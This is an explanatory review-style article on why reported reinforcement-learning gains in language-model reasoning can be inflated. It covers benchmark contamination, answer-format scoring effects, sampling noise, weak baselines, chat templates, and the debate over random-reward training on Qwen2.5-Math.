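A single example proves little, because music textbooks also print standard vocal ranges, but the comparison with Kimi K3 is more convincing. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training. The two models therefore share the same pretraining, so whatever made K3.1 Pro state these rules so much more often must have come after it. The R40 researchers also changed some task files to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the original rule.

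Moonshot may have trained on similar tasks with similar rules rather than on the hidden checks themselves, and this could teach a model to expect unstated requirements. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model towards a benchmark without using its test questions. They use "benchleaking" for cases where the test material itself enters the training data, and they describe the Kimi result as a sign, but not proof, of benchleaking.

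Text matching can't detect whether a developer trained a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's, so researchers have to test for this by changing the tasks. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the checks to match. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, and with only two models tested, it is difficult to say how much of the drop comes from familiarity with the originals.

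## How prompts and answer scoring change measured gains

Even if a model has never seen the test questions, its score depends on how researchers prompt it and how a program finds the answer in its output. A change to either can raise the score without improving the answers.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the largest planet, and option B is Jupiter. Before reinforcement learning, the model ends its reply with "The largest planet is Jupiter, option B." Afterwards it ends with "The answer is \boxed{B}", using a typesetting command that draws a box around the letter. Both replies are correct, but a scoring program that accepts only a boxed letter gives the first 0 and the second 1. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics often teaches this habit, because the reward program has to find the final answer before checking it.

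### Gains that come from answer format

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how often this happens in released models. It covers seven pairs, each a base model and a model that other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. Five start from Qwen2.5, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, once with a prompt asking for a boxed answer and once without that request.

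Lyu then scored the same outputs twice. The first scoring used extractors, the programs that find an answer in a text, copied from public code. The second used an extractor that Lyu wrote, which accepts a stated answer in a box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models. Two quantities follow:

format gain = gain with the public extractor − gain with Lyu's extractor

format share = format gain ÷ gain with the public extractor

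One pair is Qwen2.5-7B and the model that Zeng and colleagues trained from it. On 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that accepts only boxed answers and 9.8 points with Lyu's extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, which is a format share of 68%.

Lyu's headline figure is a format share of 82%, pooled over 46 comparisons, each of which covers one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor.

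The 82% applies only to multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the training domain: ARC-Challenge, the general-knowledge test MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. In 100 comparisons on these benchmarks, the new extractor found enough answers from both models. Lyu kept the 46 in which the public extractor showed a clear gain. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain or loss lowers the share to 75%. Lyu also added up the gains before dividing, so large gains count for more.

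Several extractors scored the same outputs, so the 46 comparisons are not separate experiments. They come from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and the three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the total gain. Box-only extractors account for 89%, although their developers don't use them on these benchmarks. The 82% is therefore good evidence that scoring can produce a large false gain, but it doesn't measure what share of published RLVR gains is false.

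Alibaba's scoring code, released with Qwen2.5-Math, usually takes a boxed answer first but also accepts a letter in the text. The format share was 56% in its nine comparisons, compared with 85% and 83% for the two box-only extractors. On the ARC-Challenge outputs above, it showed a gain of only 1.0 point because it credited the base model with answers that Lyu's extractor had missed, such as an option written out on its own line.

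The measured gain also depends on how much of Alibaba's code a group copies. A late step in that code searches the whole reply for a letter if the first search fails. Without that step, the gain on ARC-Challenge is 12.8 points instead of 1.0, and the format share is 84%.

The choice of extractor can turn a gain into a loss. Lyu scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Zeng and colleagues' version of it on MMLU, using the prompt that asks for a boxed answer. On the same outputs, Lyu measured a gain of 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, a gain of 3.8 with Lyu's own and a loss of 12.2 with Alibaba's. Zeng and colleagues had published a gain of 18.6 points, using a script based on Alibaba's code but a different prompt and settings. Lyu did not repeat their evaluation, so there is no basis for subtracting 82% from their figure.

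As a check on the new extractor, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written each one, and a third settled disagreements. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. No person has checked the responses.

The result did not hold for a larger pair. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with another recipe, the format share was 2% over nine comparisons. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the base model already gave one in 99% of its outputs, so training could improve the formatting very little. One pair is not enough to tell whether the difference came from the model's size, the recipe or the base model.

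On free-form mathematics questions, the format gain with the box-only extractors was close to zero because both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all their answers. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) reports a different result on GSM8K. Chang, Zhang and Wu trained their own models and scored them with a strict program, which requires the expected format, and a lenient one. The table shows one run per model.

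| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 points | 4.6 points |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 points | −0.2 points |

Differences in the prompt probably explain much of the disagreement with Lyu, since training can't raise a base model's score by teaching it to box its answers if it already does so.

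Better formatting can still be useful. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) studies models that assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen3-32B's malformed answers from about 20% to 0.42% on one type of question. That would help a hospital, but it isn't evidence that the model understands tumours better.

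### Chance and settings

Models usually choose each token partly at random. The random seed fixes those choices, the temperature sets how random they are, and a setting called top-p restricts them to the most probable tokens. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied these and other conditions for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

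| What they varied | Largest change in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs per model | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, with different graphics cards | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points for one model, none for the other |

Published results use different sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 models, all descended from Qwen2.5. Among the models with reported settings, temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7 and the number of answers sampled per question from 1 to 64.

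They also compared three prompt formats: a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did worst with the bare question, but Wu and colleagues found that a chat template lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Using the same prompt before and after training is therefore not always a fair test, because the trained model may have been trained with that template when the base model wasn't. A limit on answer length can also make the comparison unfair, because it cuts off models that write long answers.

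Much of the noise comes from small benchmarks. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

AIME has 30 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. If two models took separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 13 points. With 500 questions, as in MATH-500, the standard error of a single score is 2.2 points.

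Rerunning the same 30 questions with new seeds usually gives a smaller spread than the binomial formula does, because a model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. Across ten seeds on AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while the formula gives 8.3 points at that accuracy. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from 4.8 to 1.5 points (4.8 ÷ √10). Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

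Those ten runs don't show how the model would do on 30 other questions, or whether a second training run would produce an equally good model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls results from one seed "an anecdote" and recommends calculating intervals over several independent seeds.

### Equal budgets and fair baselines

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested released models under standard conditions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did the same with their own setup in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaging scores over 32 runs. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for three models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

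| Model | Originally reported | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |

The two re-tests agree closely, and their scores are well below those originally reported. Open-RS3's score in the last column is one point above the starting model's 28.7%, which is well within the noise. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead is about three times its standard error over the ten runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues consider it the only robust improvement among the models trained from this checkpoint.

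Not every published score was too high. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% on AIME 2024 for a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers had reported 50.0%. They warn that the original reports used different measures, so the gaps show how sensitive scores are to the evaluation method and don't establish that anyone made a mistake.

One such difference is the number of attempts. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A paper that reports pass@8 for the trained model and pass@1 for the base model would therefore show a 64-point gain even if the two models were identical. To avoid this kind of error, Tu and colleagues ask for the same number of attempts for both models, a curve showing accuracy as that number grows, at least three seeds, and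 one benchmark with no sign of memorization.

They also want researchers to report unanswered questions. In their test on factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size and family left 103. On the questions that both attempted, the reasoning model was less accurate (10.0% against 12.5%). A model that stops answering "I don't know" gets some extra questions right by chance, without any added knowledge. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning behaved almost the same way, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

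A baseline score that is too low can produce an apparent gain even when the trained model's score is accurate. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting scores in seven popular papers with figures from Alibaba or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce the same gains without training. Their argument rests on published numbers, and a better test setup might also raise the trained models' scores, so the gains are unproven but not necessarily zero.

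Hochlehnert and colleagues reproduced the gain that Zeng and colleagues reported on MATH-500. They measured 64.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 77.9% for the version trained with reinforcement learning, almost exactly the original figures. However, Alibaba's own instruct model scored 77.1%, so reinforcement learning achieved about as much on this benchmark as ordinary post-training. The re-test used the same 500 questions, so it can't rule out memorization.

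Recent papers follow these recommendations unevenly. *RL-IF* (2026) reports at least three seeds for every experiment, with standard errors. Because of the cost, *Focal Reward* (2026) averages several evaluation runs but doesn't repeat all its training runs, and *ToolSearcher* (2026) gives no error bars. Lyu also looked at 18 releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results from outside the training domain. Thirteen came from extracting answers from generated text, and three had no explanation of the method.

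Checking the extractor takes far less compute than repeating the training. Researchers who keep their models' outputs can rescore them with a second extractor on a laptop. Before starting reinforcement learning, they can also count how many of the base model's answers an extractor finds.

### Qwen3's thinking switch

A setting in the chat template controls whether Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when this setting is off, the template inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned in post-training to answer right after it.

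The effect of turning thinking on depends on the task. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) covers five Qwen3 models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. With identical weights and task prompts, thinking lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.5 points. On a similar test in 14 Indic languages, *IndicIFEval* (2026) reports gains of about 5 to 8 points from thinking. The largest difference is in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), where thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, by 22.2 points.

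A study that tests a Qwen3 model with thinking off before training and on afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of training. Using the same setting for both tests doesn't always solve the problem. In the medical coding study, fine-tuned models stopped reasoning even when thinking was on.

### Which problems are particular to Qwen

Small benchmarks, lucky seeds and unequal numbers of attempts would distort results for any model family. Format gains also occur outside Qwen, as the SmolLM2 result shows, but they depend on where a model puts its answers. In Lyu's pilot, reinforcement learning led Llama-3.1-8B to put answers where Lyu's extractor could not find them. Measured accuracy fell by 19 points on 100 questions, although the trained model was slightly more accurate on the answers the extractor found. A box-only extractor showed no change, because the model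 did not box its answers before or after training.

A switchable thinking mode isn't unique to Qwen either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* includes Tencent's Hunyuan models, which have one too.

Qwen2.5-Math's chat template includes a default message asking the model to box its answer, so a prompt that seems to leave the format open still requests a boxed answer. Other groups have adopted Alibaba's scoring code. Zeng and colleagues based their evaluation script on it and tested models from several developers, so its quirks can affect scores for Llama and Mistral as well.

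## Training Qwen with random or wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning can create the same illusion of progress as a change of prompt or scoring program. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by the equivalent of a coin toss. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the same training rewarded correct answers.

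Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right, so they could not have taught the model any mathematics. The model still made almost three quarters of the usual gain, and researchers disagree about where that gain came from.

### The rewards and the gains

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of competition problems. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions. Only the reward differed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

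| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | it matches the known solution | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, using only questions where the common answer is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
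| Format | it contains a boxed expression, whatever is in the box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding incorrect answers may still have favoured mostly sound reasoning, because the wrong answers came from the model itself and Shao and colleagues think many of them were close to the right ones. The model also had to finish its solution and state an answer clearly for the program to find a match.

The random reward worked more slowly than the others, but it produced gains of 15 to 20 points whether the chance of earning a 1 was 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1%. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain any reward, which is roughly one question per round. When no answer could earn a reward, the model didn't change, as expected.

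The gains shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, the model gained 15.3 points with true rewards and a little over 10 with random, incorrect or format rewards. On AIME 2025, which the model can't have memorized, true rewards clearly worked better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each of the 30 questions and warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing.

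The training was repeated on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved with every reward except the random one, which had no clear effect. This is an important limit on the main result, which comes from the specialized mathematics model, because many academic studies start from the general model. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with true rewards. The Llama models stayed flat or got worse with most of the uninformative rewards.

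### Writing code that never runs

Shao and colleagues looked for habits that the training might be strengthening and found an odd one. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no means of running it. It wrote a program, wrote down what the program would print, and carried on from there. The researchers call this code reasoning. The model got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only the lower figure fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

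The uninformative rewards all made the model write code in its answers more often. With random rewards, code eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers. With true rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

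To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before this training, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of the general Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. They also tried rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers, and its score improved at least as much as it had with the opening sentence.

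But code doesn't explain all of the gains. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the format reward stopped working, while the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Qwen2.5-Math also tends to repeat text, and a reward that only excluded answers with a string repeated more than ten times raised the model's scores.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B instead improved by using less code. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its answers, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% in ordinary language. About 94% of its average gain came from questions on which it switched from code to ordinary language. Both models improved mostly by switching between methods they already had.

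### Clipping

None of this explains why random rewards would favour a useful habit. GRPO scores answers relative to each other, so it penalises some while rewarding others. When the rewards are random, if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too, and the two effects cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. With the usual cap of 0.2, the limit for a rewarded token is:

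largest rewarded increase = 0.2 × old probability

A token with a probability of 0.6 can therefore gain 0.12, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

Both limits are 20% above the old value, but a rare token reaches its limit sooner. Suppose an update adds 0.2 to the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability. The rare token goes from 0.01 to about 0.0122, just past its limit of 0.012. The common token goes from 0.6 to about 0.647, well short of 0.72. From then on, rewards can't raise the rare token's probability, but penalties can still lower it. A token at 0.85 can never reach its limit, because that limit would be a probability of 1.02.

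Over many rounds, this would make the model do more of whatever it already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which helps it. Llama models have no comparable behavior to strengthen, so the same mechanism would not help them.

The researchers tested the idea by training without clipping. Random rewards increased the use of code and raised the score by about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable gain in 650 steps without it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when they removed clipping from the program, results varied greatly between random seeds and some runs reached high scores. They also avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes, but those runs made one update per round instead of eight, so the model trained much less.

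The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation, as Shao and colleagues also did at ICML 2026.

Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with random rewards and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. They calculated that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

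That calculation isn't conclusive because it compares the sizes of the signals and ignores their direction. With random rewards, the larger signal is noise that pushes the model up as often as down, so much of it cancels over hundreds of updates, while a small push that always goes the same way adds up. The runs without clipping are better evidence. Both groups saw improvement in some of them, which suggests that clipping is at most one contributor.

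*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports gains without clipping or the use of correct answers. But its reward favours answers with a certain format and length, which pushes the model in a consistent direction, so the result is only weak evidence about coin-toss rewards.

### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think that random rewards help models that are already good at the questions they train on. Their main evidence is that the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math:

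- DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained further on R1's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards. Its training broke down around step 150, but a run with clipping also improved.
- QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training on past AIME problems.
- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but probably saw the same benchmark questions, failed to achieve similar gains.

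QwQ is itself a Qwen model, so only the Llama result extends the finding beyond the Qwen family. That Llama model had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, and Chen and colleagues say that both R1 and the Llama base model show contamination on MATH-500. They agree with Shao and colleagues that ordinary Llama base models get worse with random rewards. The experiments show that the effect can occur outside the Qwen family, but they don't rule out memorized answers as a cause.

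The theory behind the explanation measures how much a random reward misdirects training. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question and c of them are right. Correct rewards would favour the right answers by a certain total amount. Random rewards lose, on average:

expected loss = c × (G − c) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right, 3 if 12 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. The loss is therefore smaller for a strong model, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the model more likely to improve.

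The formula explains why strong models are more stable, but it is less useful for explaining why they improve. The expected loss equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers, so random rewards give those answers no advantage on average. The formula is also symmetrical, and a model with two right answers out of 16 has the same expected loss as one with 14. Chen and colleagues point out that the errors differ between those cases, because a weak model receives more rewards for wrong answers, but this doesn't identify what makes a strong model improve.

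### Memory and the chat template

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete more than half of the questions in MATH-500 when given only part of each one, and they think random rewards help it recall answers. They argue that if random rewards worked because of the model's strong mathematical ability, the same training should also work on questions the model can't have seen.

They tested this with RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. One example takes ten steps and combines fractions, squares and products. Since the program creates the questions fresh, no copy of them can be in Qwen's training data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of these questions with three kinds of reward:

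- Correct rewards brought steady gains. The trained model did better than the untrained one's estimated ceiling, which was the share of questions it could solve at least once in 16 attempts.
- Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.
- Inverted rewards, which pay 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, quickly damaged the model's ability.

This is strong evidence that random rewards don't generally improve Qwen's mathematics. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the gains on MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in other ways. Code helped on MATH-500 by letting the model choose a better method, and working out a long expression leaves little room for that. The untrained model was also less accurate on longer expressions, and Chen and colleagues would expect random rewards to fail on questions that a model finds hard. *Probe with Participation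 Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on generated problems in some OLMo checkpoints, which leaked benchmark questions can't explain.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training. The wording overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, which they take as a sign that the model was retrieving text it already knew. The overlap would also fit a model that was already good at MATH-500 and needed few changes.

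They also found that the score before training depended on the chat template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so it has had little training with the template. Without it, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding. With the template, it scored about 22 points lower, close to the 49.4% from which Shao and colleagues started.

The template may account for most of the gain from random rewards. Adding 21.4 points to 49.4% gives 70.8%, slightly below what the untrained model scores without a template. True rewards bring it to 78.5%, about six points above that no-template score. These comparisons are approximate because the two groups used different evaluation programs, but Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own training runs, where much of the apparent learning consisted of getting used to the template.

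Shao and colleagues also found that a meaningless prompt could raise the untrained model's score. When they put a passage of "Lorem ipsum" filler text in front of each question, the model scored 68.8%, 19.4 points more than with Alibaba's default prompt. Not every meaningless prompt helps, but this one raised the score almost as much as 300 steps of training with meaningless rewards.

Wu and colleagues interpret the return to the no-template score as recall, but a model could also return to that score by recovering a real skill that an unfamiliar format had suppressed. The result does show that 49.4% is a poor baseline. Memory may explain part of why the model scores as high as 72.2% without any training.

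The model may remember the wording of questions rather than whole questions. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a benchmark question change, but stops using code when the story around them is rewritten. Nathan Lambert, a coauthor, suspects that Alibaba trained the model on questions with the same wording as the test questions but different numbers. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, he says he still loves the Qwen models, but this behaviour makes them "messier to do science on".

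Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2.5-Math makes the suspicion plausible. According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba lists GSM8K and MATH there among the sources for the model's synthetic training data, and acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and test questions are so similar.

### Looking for memory inside the network

Yan and colleagues examined a model that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards, to find where it retrieves memorized answers. They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to giving each token in the text a probability of one half.

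During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. Both figures rose for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

They then copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained model, one layer at a time, and measured how many correct answers this restored. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which is thought to store much of the model's knowledge. Copying the feed-forward activity restored more correct answers than copying the attention activity. The effect remained strong up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

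Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that layers 21 onwards adapt the model's internal state to it. In a separate analysis, the feed-forward parts had changed most around layers 21 and 22. Llama showed neither pattern.

The main weakness is that they treated every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. But if training also got the model used to the chat template or made it more likely to use code, those questions include many that it solved without memory. The layers could then be where the model recovers its usual method rather than where it looks up an answer. The effect was also strong in earlier layers, so the experiment shows more clearly where the process ends than where it starts.

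Their neuron-damping test is better evidence of memory, but it undid only about a seventh of the new correct answers.

The researchers don't think memorization explains all of the improvement. Random and incorrect rewards also raised the model's score slightly on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this small gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

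Alibaba employees have co-written papers on different sides of this argument. Two of the researchers who attribute the gains to memorized benchmark questions work at the company. Chen and colleagues, who argue that contamination can't account for the gains, include a researcher at Alibaba's DAMO research institute. Neither paper uses Qwen's training data, so the affiliations gave readers no extra evidence.

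### Doubts that random rewards help at all

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reject the finding in *Heuristics considered harmful*. In their experiments, random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, they attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

Their training differed from that of Shao and colleagues in several ways:

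| Setting | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |

They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the 4,096 that Qwen2.5-Math can handle, which may have cut off solutions that would have been correct. With updates a fifth as large, a slow effect could easily fail to appear in a run of the same length. Their result therefore doesn't refute the original one, but it suggests that the effect depends on the settings, which would be unexpected if random rewards had uncovered a robust ability.

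The gain looks real under the original conditions. Wu and colleagues reproduced it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same setup, and Chen and colleagues obtained gains in some of their runs. Its size is less certain. The first figures Lambert published were 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for true ones, compared with 21.4 and 29.1 in the paper. Lambert's first figure for the format reward was higher than the paper's, at 19.8 compared with 13.8.

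### Methods that need few or no correct answers

The finding casts doubt on a group of methods that researchers had developed on Qwen to avoid needing many correct answers. Wu and colleagues list several whose large gains came from Qwen2.5 and which did not carry over to Llama or OLMo:

- Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one.
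- One-example reinforcement learning uses a single question with a known answer and trains on it over and over.
- Entropy minimization trains a model to be more certain of its own output. Related methods reward it for answers in which it is confident or consistent.

Shao and colleagues tried test-time and one-example training on ten models. Both methods improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the methods because the researchers didn't tune the settings of test-time training for each new model and used the same example for every model in one-example training. On Qwen2.5-7B, their one-example run reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while a checkpoint from the method's inventors scored 71.2%.

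Random rewards are a fairer baseline than the untrained model for judging what these methods add on Qwen. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one-example training raised the MATH-500 score by 26.0 points and majority voting raised it by 27.1. Both gains are only about five points larger than the gain from random rewards, though that difference may be a real advantage.

Majority voting can also produce correct rewards when the majority answer is wrong, for a reason that doesn't depend on Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on faulty rewards, describes a test-time run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, always wrongly, and its most common answer appears twice. Those two answers are wrongly rewarded, but the other 14 correctly get zero.

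The same run raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because Qwen2.5 had partly memorized AIME 2024 and the method trains on the test questions.

These methods do less well over longer training. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, every self-generated reward collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps on large training sets. In one majority-vote run, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in some 260 steps, while the reward the model earned for agreeing with its own majority answer kept rising. In another study, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, even though their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

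Entropy minimization has a similar limit, because becoming more certain helps a model that is usually right but may make it settle on its mistakes if it is usually wrong. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more certain of its output during random-reward training, but its score on hard AIME problems only fluctuated.

The methods remain useful for bringing out what a model can already do, at least in short runs, but they need some outside checking to go further. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, provided the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random.

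### Why the question is still open

In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. They call the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

They also explain why the result conflicts with theory. A simple measure of a reward's quality subtracts its two error rates from 1:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of right answers not rewarded

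A perfect reward has a J of 1. A coin toss rewards half of the wrong answers and misses half of the right ones, so its J is 0, and a model should learn nothing from it. The general Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when another group reversed the rewards for half of its training questions. With 40% reversed, it reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, improved with a reward whose J was 0, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model's strong existing habits can override the theory's prediction.

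Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so they offer little help in choosing between the explanations. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the model, and adding runs with random and format rewards for comparison. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives similar advice. Each extra run takes as much computing as a real one, about a day on eight A100 graphics cards in Shao and colleagues' setup.

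## Repeating the same experiment on several model families

If a training method improves reasoning in general, it should also work on models that Alibaba didn't make. Researchers can check this by repeating an experiment on a different starting model with the same method, training questions and amount of training. If the result disappears, it depended on something in the original model. This test doesn't require access to the models' pretraining data, but the outcome is often ambiguous.

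| Pattern | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on every family | No single developer's data explains the gain | All the models may have seen the same benchmark questions, or the scoring program may favour trained models |
| It works only on Qwen | The gain depends on something in Qwen | The cause could be memorized questions, reasoning habits, mathematical knowledge or the prompt format |
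| It works only on benchmarks older than the model | Memorized questions probably contribute | The newer benchmarks may be harder, or too small to reveal a modest gain |
| It works only on benchmarks newer than the model | Memorized test questions can't explain the gain | Scores on the older benchmarks may have been too high to rise much further |

A result that holds for two model families may not hold for a third. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), Llama, Qwen and OLMo all learned their training questions under the same minimal setup, but OLMo's scores on new questions only fluctuated, unlike those of the other two.

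### One recipe on ten models

Zeng and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models and four from other developers. Each model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose by between 8.8 and 22.3 points. The table shows scores before and after training for six of the ten.

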